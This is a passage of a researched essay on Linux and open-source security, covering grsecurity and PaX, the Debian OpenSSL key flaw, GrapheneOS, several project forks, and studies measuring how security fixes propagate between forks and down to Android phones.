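Linux users who wanted stronger defences usually applied a patch set instead of changing operating systems. Openwall (2025) dates the first such patches to the mid-1990s and the combination of grsecurity and PaX to 2001. Brad Spengler wrote grsecurity, which includes PaX, the work of a developer known only as PaX Team. PaX first protected ordinary programs, for instance by stopping them from running data as code and by loading them at unpredictable addresses. Later versions also protected the kernel. Grsecurity's additions included rules for what each program may do.

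One of the kernel protections, PAX_REFCOUNT, shows how much work such a patch set involves. The kernel holds many objects that several programs use at once, such as open files. Each object has a counter. The kernel adds one to it when something starts using the object and subtracts one when that use ends, and it frees the object's memory when the counter reaches zero. An attack on the counter goes like this:

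1. A kernel programmer forgets to subtract one in some rarely used piece of code.
2. The attacker triggers that code again and again, and the counter goes up each time.
3. After about 4.3 billion additions a 32-bit counter wraps around to zero.
4. The kernel frees the object although programs are still using it. The attacker fills the freed memory with data of their own, and the kernel treats that data as the original object.

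In January 2016 the security firm Perception Point published an attack of this kind on the part of Linux that stores keys. It gave an ordinary user full administrator rights after incrementing a counter for about half an hour.

PAX_REFCOUNT adds a check after each addition. Processors set a flag when a number passes the highest positive value it can hold, about 2.1 billion for these counters. If the flag is set, the kernel reverses the addition and kills the offending process. The programmer's mistake remains in the code, but the object then stays in memory until the machine restarts, which wastes a little space and gives the attacker nothing to exploit.

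PaX applied this check to nearly all counters of this type, so it also covered bugs that nobody had found yet. But some counters, such as those for network statistics, are supposed to wrap around. PaX Team had to find and exempt each of these, or the kernel would kill healthy programs. Every new version of Linux added more counters to sort through.

### Why public access ended in 2017

On 26 April 2017, *Passing the Baton* (Spengler and PaX Team, 2017) announced that the patches for Linux 4.9 would be the last available free of charge. Spengler's company, Open Source Security, had restricted its stable patches to customers two years earlier. It now stopped publicly releasing the test versions and PaX too.

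In the accompanying FAQ, *Passing the Baton* (2017), grsecurity said that after 16 years of free releases its developers wanted newcomers to gain experience and wanted to concentrate on new defences. In *The status of grsecurity upstream and hardened-sources downstream* (2017), Anthony Basile, who maintained Gentoo's hardened kernel, attributed the withdrawal to disputes over how other people were using the patches. Both accounts could be true, but a company that wanted only to train newcomers would have had little reason to withdraw its code.

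The patches were under the GPL, the same open-source licence as Linux, so anyone could keep developing the last public version under another name. Customers could also legally pass on the newer patches, but the company's terms let it cut off future updates to any customer who did.

### What the distributions lost

Arch Linux ended its official support the next day. Micay (2017) explained in *End of official PaX and grsecurity support in Arch Linux* that the packages would fall behind on fixing known vulnerabilities and that the grsecurity developers did not want their trademarks on outdated versions.

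Hardened Gentoo, a version of the Gentoo distribution built for security, depended more heavily on grsecurity. Its kernel consisted mainly of the grsecurity patches, and some programs needed special markings to run under PaX. Basile wrote that this work had touched every part of Gentoo. Much of it also helped people outside Gentoo. Spengler and PaX Team credited Gentoo's volunteers with repairing ordinary programs that broke under stricter memory rules, repairs that later benefited other security systems.

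Basile said nothing for two months because he saw the reasons as more political than technical, then told users in June that he could not continue. Several users asked him to keep the 4.9 version for as long as the main kernel's developers supported it. Francisco Blas Izquierdo Riera, another member of the team, suggested relying on Mathias Krause, a grsecurity contributor who was updating the last public patches by himself. That would give users a few more years, but without support for new hardware.

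In August 2017, Izquierdo Riera announced that Gentoo would remove the hardened kernel by the end of September because the team couldn't promise regular fixes (*sys-kernel/hardened-sources removal*). He recommended Gentoo's ordinary kernel instead. He mentioned Krause's version and another that Daniel Micay had started, but said the team could not vouch for either. Gentoo kept its hardened compiler settings, which protect ordinary programs, though those settings would work less well without the hardened kernel.

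Only weeks earlier, the old kernel had resisted some of the attacks known as Stack Clash. Users therefore gave up better defences for a reliable supply of fixes. That was probably the right choice, since even strong defences lose value as known flaws accumulate, but they had to make it because a handful of people had stopped publishing. The licence let anyone continue the work, but very few people had the skill and time to do so.

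### Moving the protections into the main kernel

If the kernel's own developers accept a protection, they help maintain it, and every Linux user can use it. Openwall organised an early attempt to get protections accepted in 2011 with a student, Vasiliy Kulikov. In 2015, Kees Cook, a security engineer at Google, started a larger effort, the Kernel Self-Protection Project, to bring defences from PaX, grsecurity and elsewhere into Linux.

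PAX_REFCOUNT was among them. In late 2016, developers from Intel and elsewhere proposed it in roughly its original form, with checks on all such counters except those a programmer had exempted. The kernel's maintainers refused to change how every counter behaved. One of them, Peter Zijlstra, wrote a separate kind of counter called refcount_t, which went into Linux 4.11 in April 2017. It protects only the places where a programmer has switched to the new kind. When one of these counters runs too high, the kernel freezes it and records a warning but doesn't kill the process.

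Network programmers objected that even this was too slow, so Cook adapted PaX's faster method for Linux 4.14 that November, with PaX Team's help. On the day the patches went private, Cook wrote that PaX Team had been helping with the details just the night before (quoted in Schaufler, 2017, *It looks like there will be no more public versions of PaX*).

The kernel's maintainers treated other protections in much the same way:

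- **Copy checks.** Linux 4.8 took a check from PaX in October 2016 that stops the kernel from copying more data than an object holds, a mistake similar to Heartbleed. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, refused a stricter second part in November 2017 because it could kill programs that had done nothing wrong. It went in the following April with a mode that only issued warnings.
- **Stack clearing.** Alexander Popov began adapting a PaX feature that wipes leftover data from the kernel's working memory in 2017. Torvalds turned down an early request to merge it, and it finally appeared in Linux 4.20 at the end of 2018.
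- **Control of program flow.** PaX's RAP, which stops an attacker from making the kernel jump to the wrong piece of code, never went in. Google's engineers added a different system with a similar purpose in 2021.

Torvalds's objection has some merit. Most people who run Linux never chose a hardened kernel, and a defence that kills a program over a harmless bug harms them. Spengler's customers chose strictness and could tolerate the failures. A patch set can therefore be stricter than the main kernel, even when the same people write the code for both.

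Hardening features are also slow to reach users after Linux accepts them. Cook (2021), in *Kernel Self-Protection Project*, counted more than three billion active Android devices, most of which ran Linux 4.14 from 2017. The devices on 4.14 lacked stack clearing unless someone had backported it, almost three years after Linux adopted it.

By 2025 much of the easier work was done. In *Kernel Hardening Ten Years Deep*, Cook (2025) lists one of the harder remaining problems as flaws that let the kernel keep using memory after freeing it. Safer counters prevent only one cause of these flaws.

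### The Debian change that made keys guessable

A change to Debian's copy of OpenSSL shows what can happen without the kind of review that delayed the kernel protections. Debian, like most Linux distributions, makes its own small changes to the programs it packages. In 2006 a testing tool warned that OpenSSL was reading memory before anything had been stored there. The Debian maintainer traced the warnings to two lines of code and removed both.

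One of the lines was safe to remove, but the other mixed unpredictable data into the pool from which OpenSSL drew its random numbers. Without it, almost the only thing that varied was the process ID, a number between 1 and 32,768 that Linux gives to each running program. There should be too many possible encryption keys for anyone to try them all, but a Debian machine could now create only about 32,000 of any given type and size, so an attacker could generate every one in advance.

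The maintainer had asked about the lines on an OpenSSL mailing list, and a member of the OpenSSL team supported removing them if that helped with debugging. Nobody at OpenSSL reviewed the finished change as code that millions of people would depend on. The change reached users in September 2006, and Ubuntu and other Debian-based distributions copied it. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered the problem, and Debian announced it in May 2008.

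Installing the corrected package did not fix existing weak keys. Administrators had to find and replace every key made on an affected machine in those 20 months, including OpenSSH keys that people had copied to servers running other systems. A well-meant two-line change had caused the problem. The programs worked normally throughout, so users had no sign of it.

### GrapheneOS and the end of CopperheadOS

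GrapheneOS is a hardened version of Android distributed as a complete phone operating system. Micay, who had maintained the grsecurity packages for Arch, started it in late 2014. According to GrapheneOS's *History*, the project began by bringing OpenBSD's memory allocator and the PaX patches to Android phones. Google later adopted many of the early changes or wrote its own versions.

The system was called CopperheadOS while a company named Copperhead sponsored it. Micay and the chief executive, James Donaldson, each owned half of the company. In 2018 they fell out over control of the project and its signing keys. Phones accept only updates signed with the developer's secret key, so whoever has the key can repair every phone or put malicious software on it. Micay had the only copy. GrapheneOS says that Donaldson demanded the key to win business, and that Micay deleted it to protect users.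 This account is one side of a legal dispute, as the company has sued Micay and Donaldson gives a different history of the project.

Neither man could update the existing phones any longer, so flaws found later in the phones' software went unfixed. GrapheneOS accepts this and says Micay considered it the least bad option.

Micay then renamed the project and kept it open, while Copperhead hired contractors to build a closed version. According to GrapheneOS, the closed version repeatedly fell behind, so the contractors had to start again from a newer copy of Micay's work. Copperhead eventually discontinued it, and GrapheneOS says some customers' phones became unusable when the company's servers went offline.

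CopperheadOS depended on one developer and one set of keys. GrapheneOS, the surviving project, still needs to guard its keys, but it now has about ten full-time developers. It pays them from donations, and a non-profit foundation has handled the money since 2023.

### How far GrapheneOS depends on Google

GrapheneOS's developers must adapt their changes to each new version of Android, and how hard that is depends on Google. Google released Android 16 on 10 June 2025. GrapheneOS's version followed on 30 June, according to *Corrections/elaborations on some points*, a reader comment by the project's community manager (matchboxbananasynergy, 2025). The job usually takes about two days, but it took longer this time because Google had stopped publishing some of the code for its Pixel phones. In the meantime, the developers added the new driver and firmware fixes to Android 15.

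GrapheneOS has since gained early access to security fixes through a phone maker. Google gives phone makers several months' notice of upcoming patches and lets them ship the fixes in finished software before it publishes the source code. GrapheneOS offers these fixes in optional "security preview" releases and believed it was the first to do so, ahead even of Google's own Pixel software. The preview of 30 November 2026 contained patches from Google's security bulletins up to May 2027, according to Releasebot's *GrapheneOS Release Notes* (2026).

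Releasing these fixes early has drawbacks. A non-disclosure agreement stops GrapheneOS from publishing their source code until Google does, so outsiders cannot fully check the most recent security changes, even though the system is open source. The work also takes much of one full-time developer's time, partly because Google writes the patches for a different version of Android than GrapheneOS uses. If attackers compare a preview release with the version before it, they may discover flaws that most other Android phones still have.

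Until now GrapheneOS has supported only Google's Pixel phones. Sharma (2026), in *GrapheneOS' Motorola plans include 7 years of updates, foldables, and more*, reports that it is working with Motorola to support Motorola phones too, and that the first supported models should arrive in 2027. Bhatia (2026), in *Motorola just gave privacy fans a big reason to consider the Signature*, names the Signature 27 as one of them.

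GrapheneOS requires seven years of updates for each phone it supports. Motorola's 2026 models came close to meeting its other requirements, according to GrapheneOS (2026), but lacked memory tagging, among other features. With memory tagging, the processor labels each block of memory and stops a program that tries to reach a block with the wrong label. It catches many of the errors that PaX and OpenBSD's developers tried to contain in software. The partnership with Motorola will make GrapheneOS less dependent on Google's phones, though it will still need Google's code and patches.

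## Forks over governance, licences and abandoned projects

CopperheadOS stopped getting fixes because its two owners fell out over who controlled it. Many forks begin with a similar dispute over governance, a licence or a company's plans. Others begin because the original developers have abandoned the project. After any split, someone has to fix the flaws in both copies.

### io.js and Node.js

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, mostly on servers. In December 2014, when the company Joyent ran the project, several of its main contributors forked it as io.js. The Register (2015) reports that they wanted a formal technical committee in charge, with no single company holding undue influence. *Was This Trip Really Necessary?*, by NodeSource, a company that worked on both versions, adds complaints that releases were too infrequent and used outdated versions of V8, the Google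 engine that executes the JavaScript. This also affected security, because old versions of V8 lack Google's later fixes.

Version 1.0 of io.js came out in January 2015, and its developers made more commits that month than Node.js had ever had in a comparable period, according to InfoQ (2015). One programmer quoted in the article feared that several forks would multiply the effort and slow everyone down. Joyent gave way in February, when it proposed handing Node.js to an independent foundation, and the two sides agreed to reunite in June.

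Before the merger was finished, developers had to fix a flaw in V8 that affected Node.js 0.12 and every version of io.js. The flaw was in the code that turns raw bytes into text, and an attacker could crash a server by putting specially crafted data in the body of a web request. Details had leaked to a public forum, so the developers rushed out the fix on the evening of 3 July, at the start of an American holiday weekend. In an apology that T.C. (2015) forwarded to users of the Fedora Linux distribution, they explained that they had hoped to finish by midday but needed the rest of the day to test V8, io.js and Node.js. Fedora's users were not affected because they were still on Node.js 0.10, which never had the flaw.

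Fedor Indutny wrote the fix and five other developers helped release it. They needed three releases, one for Node.js and two for io.js. The older io.js line also received other changes that day, including two OpenSSL updates (Furukawa, 2015, *Weekly Update*). The fork therefore added testing and packaging, but the developers had to write the fix only once, because they were already working together.

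To merge the code, they started from io.js and accepted, amended or rejected each change made to Node.js since the split. The Node.js Foundation (2015) announced the result, Node.js 4.0, that September. The release had the same version of V8 as the Chrome browser and a plan for long-term support, and the project had a technical committee of 15. In about nine months, the io.js developers had got nearly everything they forked Node.js for.

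The foundation settled who made the decisions, but it didn't guarantee enough people to do the work. Its successor, the OpenJS Foundation (2026), reports that until June 2026 one developer, Rafael Gonzaga, was effectively the only person using the automated tools for Node.js security releases. A second developer helped with that month's release, which fixed either 13 or 18 flaws (the foundation gives both figures), compared with the usual six or seven. Reports of flaws had jumped in February as people began using AI agents to search for them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project can no longer pay for such reports because it has lost the outside funding it relied on. An old complaint has also returned, because Node.js promises a kind of compatibility that makes V8 hard to upgrade, and some releases still ship with a version that is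 months old.

### OpenOffice and LibreOffice

The developers of OpenOffice, an office suite, split into two projects and never reunited. Sun Microsystems published the suite's code in 2000, and Oracle later bought Sun and lost interest in the project. In September 2010 some of the community set up the Document Foundation and forked the suite as LibreOffice. In June 2011 Oracle gave OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects.

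Linux Pro Magazine's *End of OpenOffice?* reports that most of OpenOffice's developers moved to LibreOffice. In 2016 Dennis Hamilton, who chaired the Apache OpenOffice project, warned that it might have to close. His most serious concern was that the project sometimes had to tell the public about a vulnerability when it had no update to offer.

One flaw shows how far apart the two projects had drifted. An office document can contain a "floating frame", a window that displays another file. Both suites loaded that file from an outside address without asking the user, so opening a document could make the computer contact an attacker's server. LibreOffice's *CVE-2023-2255 Remote documents loaded without prompt via IFrame* (2023) announced a fix on 24 May 2023. Apache OpenOffice (2025) did not release its fix, in version 4.1.16, until 10 November 2025. During this patch lag of almost two and a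 half years, attackers could learn from LibreOffice's notice what to look for in OpenOffice.

The same OpenOffice release fixed a worse variant, in which the link could also send the attacker system settings and environment variables, which sometimes contain passwords. *CVE-2025-64407* (Marchiori, 2025) notes that LibreOffice had already reported this flaw too, under a 2024 CVE number.

OpenOffice's developers could not simply copy LibreOffice's work, because the code had been diverging since 2010 and Apache does not allow code under LibreOffice's licences in its projects' source. LibreOffice's developers can take code from OpenOffice, whose licence is more permissive, so fixes can move easily only from OpenOffice, which has few developers, to LibreOffice, which has many.

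heise online's *Because of security vulnerabilities* reports that minutes of Apache's March 2025 board meeting listed three OpenOffice vulnerabilities more than a year old. LibreOffice's developers accused Apache of faking activity with trivial edits. They are a rival with an obvious interest, but heise online looked at the code repository and found mostly corrected typos and small changes to translations. Apache replied that OpenOffice had an active management committee. It was still an Apache project in June 2026, although the Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that it submitted no report that month.

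The developers who left OpenOffice to start LibreOffice took most of the expertise with them, but they could not use the OpenOffice name. Technology sites still recommended OpenOffice in 2025, eleven years after its last release with new features. Users who switched to LibreOffice got prompt fixes. Those who stayed with OpenOffice were probably worse off than if the developers had not left, though this assumes Oracle would have kept enough of them, which is doubtful.

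### Redis and Valkey

After Redis split, both sides kept enough paid developers. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a database that holds its data in memory for speed, announced that new versions would no longer have an open-source licence, mainly to stop cloud companies from selling Redis as a service without paying. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last open version, with backers including Amazon, Google and Oracle. Foster points out that few companies have taken a project out of open source, and that fewer still have provoked a fork by doing so.

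Valkey's developers inherited all of Redis's undiscovered flaws, including one that had been in the code for about 13 years. Redis and Valkey both let users run small scripts on the server in the language Lua. A malicious script could make Lua free memory that was still in use, then exploit the error to break out of the restricted environment scripts run in and run any code on the machine. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found the flaw, and Redis rated its severity 10 out of 10. Both projects released fixes on 3 October 2025.

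Redis and Valkey could hardly have managed that without coordinating in private, despite being competitors. It also helped that the codebases had split only 18 months earlier and that both teams were paid. Redis employs its own developers, and many of Valkey's developers work for cloud companies that run the software for customers and would themselves suffer from an attack.

Fixes may become harder to share between Redis and Valkey. Redis 7.2, the series Valkey came from, keeps its old licence, so Valkey's developers can copy fixes from that series directly. In May 2025 Redis made its newest version open source again, but under a licence whose terms would apply to Valkey if its developers copied code from that version. The return to open source benefited Redis users, and competition from Valkey very likely contributed to it.

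### TrueCrypt and VeraCrypt

TrueCrypt's anonymous developers abandoned the program, which encrypted files and whole disks, in May 2014 with a notice that it might contain unfixed security issues. By then, users already had a fork to switch to. Mounir Idrassi, a security consultant, had released VeraCrypt in 2013 because TrueCrypt made passwords too easy to guess. Such programs turn a password into a key by scrambling it many times, and an attacker has to repeat that work for every guess. TrueCrypt scrambled the password one or two thousand times, while VeraCrypt did it hundreds of thousands of times, so each guess took hundreds of times more computation.

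In September 2015 James Forshaw, a researcher at Google, found two flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows driver. One of them let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. VeraCrypt had inherited both, and Idrassi fixed them that month. Nobody fixed them in TrueCrypt, so everyone who kept using it on Windows was permanently exposed to publicly known flaws.

VeraCrypt, a fork of TrueCrypt, provided about as clear a benefit as a fork can, and it depended largely on one person, Idrassi. It also needed outside help to find its flaws. In 2016 the security firm Quarkslab, paid by a fund for open-source audits, found eight critical flaws. Some were in old TrueCrypt code, but others were in features Idrassi had added, including a new boot loader and an extra cipher.

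### How forks end in larger samples

People remember these four forks because they had notable results, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, tried to find every significant fork. In August 2011 they searched the English Wikipedia for "software fork", checked the 1,500 results and identified 220 forks. They counted a fork only if it had a new name, its own website and other infrastructure, and a separate group of developers.

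The researchers found a reason for nine forks in ten. Technical reasons were the most common, behind 60 forks, and included adding a feature that the project's leaders had refused. Another 44 forks continued a project that had stopped or seemed likely to. Of the rest, 29 were started to make development more open and community-led, 24 over legal issues, 20 for commercial strategy and 16 because of differences within the team. Five were experiments, often with the original developers' approval.

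Robles and González-Barahona's categories don't include security, though they note that many forks had two or three overlapping reasons. Zhou and colleagues don't report security as a motive either. The fork owners they interviewed mentioned ignored or rejected changes, disputes over governance and different technical goals. It is therefore unknown how often distrust of a project's security leads to a fork. A group that left because its vulnerability reports went unanswered could appear in either study as having a governance problem.

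Zhou and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, starting with the 47 million repositories that GitHub labelled as forks in June 2019. They first picked out 63,314 that showed at least one sign of independence:

- a description containing the words "fork of"
- at least three proposed changes from outsiders
- at least 100 commits of its own
- more than a year of activity
- a new name

They then removed coursework, forks that had sent much of their work back upstream, and forks with fewer than three "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a like. That left 15,306 hard forks. They checked 300 of these by hand and found that 14 had been misclassified. They could not estimate how many hard forks they had missed. Only about 36 per cent had changed their name, so users of the rest could easily confuse the fork with the original.

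The table leaves out forks made to rescue a dead or dying project, in order to compare like with like.

| What happened | Wikipedia sample, 2011 | GitHub sample, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions stayed active | 95 (55%) | 723 (5%) |
| The fork outlived the original | 21 (12%) | 7,280 (51%) |
| The fork did not outlive the original | 30 (17%) | 6,251 (44%) |
| Both stopped | 19 (11%) | not counted separately |
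| The two merged | 7 (4%) | not counted separately |
| Other | 2 (1%) | – |

(Zhou and colleagues also quote the older study's results, but they swap its figures for dead forks and dead originals.)

More than half of the forks in the Wikipedia sample left two active projects, as with Redis and Valkey, compared with only one in 20 on GitHub. Much of the gap exists because GitHub's forks include many small programs whose owners stopped working on them. Only seven of the Wikipedia forks ended in a merger, as io.js and Node.js did, and even then the developers often discarded one version.

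Robles and González-Barahona conclude that forking ensures that software survives, because the original and the fork both died in only a few cases. But they counted a project as alive if it had shown any activity since mid-2010. Corrected typos alone would be enough for OpenOffice to pass that test today.

### The forks that left no record

A more serious problem with the Wikipedia sample is that it probably omits failed rescues. All 44 of its rescue forks outlived the project they were meant to save, whereas on GitHub, 420 of the 1,052 attempts to revive a dead project (40 per cent) were active for no more than six months. Some rescues surely failed before GitHub too, but encyclopaedias seldom mention them.

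This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. Suppose people start 100 forks and 20 of them succeed. If a list includes 18 of the successes but only 9 of the 80 failures, the success rate in the list will be two-thirds, while the real rate is one-fifth.

The GitHub sample has less of this bias but still has some. A fork could qualify by lasting a year or attracting outside contributors, and forks that failed early were less likely to do either. The researchers also required both repositories to still exist, which excluded forks whose owners had deleted them. They invited only people active in the previous two years to be interviewed, and 18 of the 242 took part.

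*Forking Without Clicking* points out that a study relying on GitHub's fork labels can also miss forks made by other means, such as copying the code into a new repository. Some of these are large and successful. LibreSSL, for example, has no fork label because its developers started it inside OpenBSD's own repository. Leaving out such forks makes success look rarer than it is, though forgotten failures probably far outnumber them.

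For security, the worst outcome is a fork that gains users and then loses its maintainers, because people may keep running it for years. It may also be missing from vulnerability databases, as the QEMU fork PANDA is. CipherShed, a rival fork of TrueCrypt, had the same two Windows flaws as VeraCrypt, and its development later stopped. It is listed in the CVE catalogue only because Forshaw was examining code that CipherShed also used.

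## How security fixes travel between forks: measurements

Most forks never get the outside scrutiny that exposed CipherShed's flaws, so several research groups have used software to look for missing fixes. One group searched nearly all public code and counted the forks that seemed to lack a fix. Others picked a few families of forks and measured how long each fix took to arrive.

### Following a flaw from QEMU into PANDA

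Lefeuvre and colleagues based the widest search on how Git identifies commits. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and from the commit before it. Commits made before a fork keep the same identifiers in both copies, but later ones get new identifiers, which is why the OSV database missed PANDA's flaw.

The researchers got around this by treating all the histories as one. Software Heritage, a public archive of more than 400 million projects, stores each commit only once, however many projects share it. In the archive, QEMU and PANDA are therefore two branches of a single tree. For CVE-2019-13164, the search goes like this:

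1. The OSV vulnerability database gives the commit that introduced the flaw, which is QEMU's very first, and the commit that fixed it.
2. A program starts at the first of these and follows every line of descent in the archive, whichever project it belongs to. It labels each commit as unpatched.
3. At the fix, it switches the label to patched for that commit and everything descended from it. If two lines merge and either one contains the fix, the merged version counts as patched too.
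4. The program then reads the label on each project's latest commit. PANDA's line left QEMU's before the fix and never took it in, so PANDA's latest version is unpatched.

A maintainer can also copy a fix into a fork as a new commit with a new identifier. The program recognised these copies only if the commit message referred to the original commit, and Git adds that reference only when the maintainer asks for it.

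Lefeuvre and colleagues started from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities. They found 2.2 million forks that had carried at least one of those flaws into their own commits, and 1.7 million whose latest version still seemed to lack a fix. A few heavily copied projects account for most of these forks. The average repository had 432 affected forks, but half had five or fewer. The forks were spread over 312 hosting sites, so no single site could warn all their owners.

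### From 1.7 million forks to nine confirmed flaws

Most of the 1.7 million forks are probably personal copies that nobody runs. The researchers narrowed the list in stages to find forks with real users. A "pair" in this table is one fork and one flaw.

| Test | What remained |
|---|---|
| The latest version seems to lack a fix | 1.7 million forks |
| The fork has over 100 stars and over 10 forks of its own | 1,364 forks, 30,665 pairs |
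| The flaw is serious and the fork's main branch is active | 1,040 pairs |
| The fork still has every file that the fix changed | 586 pairs |
| The database identifies the fix clearly, and a second automatic check finds no copy of it | 195 pairs |
| A researcher reading the code finds no equivalent fix | 135 pairs |

"Vulnerable" means only that a fix is missing. The researchers did not attack any of the forks or test whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The maintainer of Sony's Xperia kernel explained that it runs on phones with ARM processors, so flaws in its code for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, can't affect it.

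Maintainers replied about 13 of the 135 pairs, confirming nine and rejecting four. If the rest of the 135 are similar, roughly half of the 195 pairs were real vulnerabilities. The count of 1.7 million is less reliable, because the second check for copied fixes was run only on the final sample. Without that check, 41 per cent of the warnings in the sample would have been correct, rather than 69 per cent. Neither rate can be applied to the full 1.7 million, because the sample was drawn from popular, active forks, which differ from abandoned copies. More than half of the sample, 100 of the 195 pairs, also came from a single fork.

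The study therefore can't show what share of forks is unsafe. It gives better evidence of why fixes are missing. Many would have been easy to apply, but most of the maintainers who replied lacked the resources.

### Cryptocurrencies copied from Bitcoin and Ethereum

A new cryptocurrency often begins as a copy of Bitcoin's code with a few settings changed, such as the number of coins. This gives researchers many forks of one program, all of them handling money.

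*BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 forks of Bitcoin and five of Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, by comparing their code instead of its history. For each of 38 fixes, the tool searched a fork for code similar to the code around the fix, then compared the lines there with the faulty and corrected versions. This method can recognise a fix that someone has adapted by hand.

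The researchers found 110 missing fixes in 13 of the 16 forks, nine of them by reading the code manually. Dogecoin lacked 16 of the 32 Bitcoin fixes, although its coins were worth over $40 billion in September 2021. In 41 cases, the flaw was already in the code when the fork split off. In another 25, the fork's developers introduced it later by copying newer Bitcoin code without the fix that followed. The remaining 44 came from combinations of several changes. Copying upstream code can therefore add flaws as well as remove them, especially if developers take new features without the later fixes.

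Some of these unfixed flaws were dangerous. One, CVE-2021-3401, let an attacker pass extra instructions to the wallet program along with a payment address. Yi and colleagues got a harmless version of the attack to work on all five forks that had the flaw. Bitcoin's developers had been discussing a fix in public since August 2019, 18 months before the flaw was announced.

By July 2022, the forks' developers had fixed 30 of the 110 flaws and agreed to fix ten more. They were more willing to act when a flaw had a CVE number. Only four of the 32 Bitcoin fixes had one, so a maintainer who watched only the CVE catalogue would have missed the other 28.

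Yi and colleagues also measured how long the forks took to release the fixes they had adopted. DigiByte kept pace with Bitcoin, which released 80 per cent of its fixes within 200 days of writing them. Bitcoin Cash, Litecoin, Dash and Bitcoin Gold each released less than 20 per cent in that time. The Ethereum forks were faster and released about half within roughly 100 days. These figures leave out every flaw that a fork never fixed, so they make the forks look faster than they were. DigiByte's developers did not answer reports of 11 other flaws, although the fork looks prompt by this measure.

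### Why the dates are hard to recover

Many developers update a fork by rebasing it, which reapplies the fork's own changes on top of the original's latest version. Bitcoin's fixes then appear in the fork's history with the dates they have in Bitcoin's history, and the fork's own commits get new dates at every rebase, so the fork's history doesn't show when a fix arrived.

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, used a public log of GitHub activity and old commits that GitHub still stores to estimate when forks applied fixes. They made three estimates for each fix, based on the first commit built on top of it, the first logged event and the first labelled release, and reported the shortest. This makes the forks look faster, sometimes by a lot. For one update to the Bitcoin protocol, Dogecoin's estimates were 244 days by commit,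 147 by logged event and 958 by release, which is how long its users waited.

Even so, the five forks in the study took between several months and a few years to adopt most of the 47 changes. DigiByte and Monacoin adopted groups of fixes together. Their developers seem to have updated on a schedule, regardless of how urgent each fix was.

The two studies disagree about Dash. Andreina and colleagues found that it adopted fixes faster than the other four, usually in 200 to 400 days, while Yi and colleagues found that 80 per cent of its fixes took more than 800 days. The studies looked at different sets of fixes, but the main reason for the difference may be that the first group could count a fix as soon as it appeared in the code, while the second waited for a release. Dash's developers told Yi and colleagues that five fixes were in their development version, awaiting release. Most users install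 only releases, so the longer figure better reflects how long they wait for a fix.

Delaying disclosure sometimes gave slow forks time to adopt a fix. In September 2017, Bitcoin's developers took less than a week to fix CVE-2017-18350, a flaw that could let a malicious proxy server run code on a user's computer. They did not publish the details until June 2019. Dogecoin, DigiByte, Monacoin and Litecoin took between 91 and 151 days to adopt the fix, well before publication. Dash adopted it in November 2019, five months after publication.

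### Vim and Neovim

Neovim is a large and active hard fork of the text editor Vim. In *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2024) traced 6,487 changes that Neovim's developers had adapted from Vim between April 2014 and August 2023.

Over that period they found 175 Vim flaws with CVE numbers, and Neovim's developers had ported the fixes for 134 of them. The other 41 may include flaws in code that Neovim no longer has. The median delay for a security fix was 37 days, and more than a quarter took over three months. About half of all ported changes took more than 180 days, so the developers prioritized security fixes.

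A 37-day delay is still long when the flaw is public. The notice for CVE-2022-0413, a serious memory flaw, appeared on 30 January 2022 with links to Vim's fix and to a working demonstration of the attack. Neovim fixed the flaw 64 days later. The vulnerability databases listed these flaws only under Vim, so a company scanning its computers for known vulnerabilities would have got no warning about Neovim.

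Much of the delay comes from adapting fixes to the fork's code. One ordinary bug fix changed only a few lines, but in that code Vim and Neovim used different types for the same variable and tested different conditions around it, so Git could not apply the change automatically. The fix reached Neovim after 568 days.

### From Linux to an Android phone

The kernel in an Android phone is the last in a chain of forks. Linux's developers copy fixes from their main version into long-term versions that change little. Google builds Android's kernel from those long-term versions. A chip maker such as Qualcomm adapts Google's kernel separately for each family of chips, and the phone maker adapts the version for its phone's chip.

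*An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces the fixes for 402 kernel flaws from Google's security bulletins of 2015 to 2019 down this chain to 26 phone models. Because phone makers often publish their source code late or incomplete, the researchers searched the compiled kernels for the processor instructions that each fix should produce. This test was right about 96 per cent of the time.

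More than half of the fixes for Linux flaws took at least 200 days to reach phones, and between 10 and 30 per cent took over a year. Fixes moved quickly from long-term Linux to Google's kernel, often on the same day, because one developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, helped maintain both. The slowest step was inside Qualcomm. For kernel 4.4, about 80 per cent of Linux fixes took 100 days or more to get from Qualcomm's main version to the version for a particular chip.

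Qualcomm moved fixes for flaws in its own code through the same step much faster. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its engineers had analysed those flaws and knew they were urgent, whereas a fix from Linux was one commit among thousands. These were rich companies with paid engineers, so money alone does not bring fixes quickly, and someone also has to recognise which changes matter.

CVE-2019-2215 shows what can happen when nobody copies a fix to older versions. An automated tester reported the flaw to Linux's developers in December 2017. After they fixed the main version, the long-term 4.4 version went without the fix for about 600 days, which left Google's Pixel 2 and Samsung's Galaxy S8 and S9 vulnerable. The study's data end in 2019, but the problem has continued. *The Doom of Device Drivers* (Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, 2025) warns Android users that their device most likely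 has known kernel flaws.

### Fixes that never reach a release

An original project can also leave its own users without a fix. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a researcher at Orca Security who searches for "backport gaps". In a backport gap, developers fix a flaw in the main branch, where they prepare future versions, but don't copy the fix into the release people are using.

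Nisimi said that a scan for such gaps had produced results "in the thousands", some of them serious flaws in well-known projects. Attackers can find these gaps easily because the commit message often includes the number of the security notice. Only the maintainers know which releases they still support, and somebody has to copy the fix into each one. Some projects have a label that is supposed to trigger the copying, but nobody applies it.

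Nisimi's figure doesn't show what share of projects has the problem. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite a more systematic study by Tan and colleagues, who checked 608 stable branches of 26 popular projects and found no patch for 80 per cent of the pairs of flaw and branch. It would therefore be unfair to judge forks as if users of the original project always got fixes at once.

### How late a fork can afford to be

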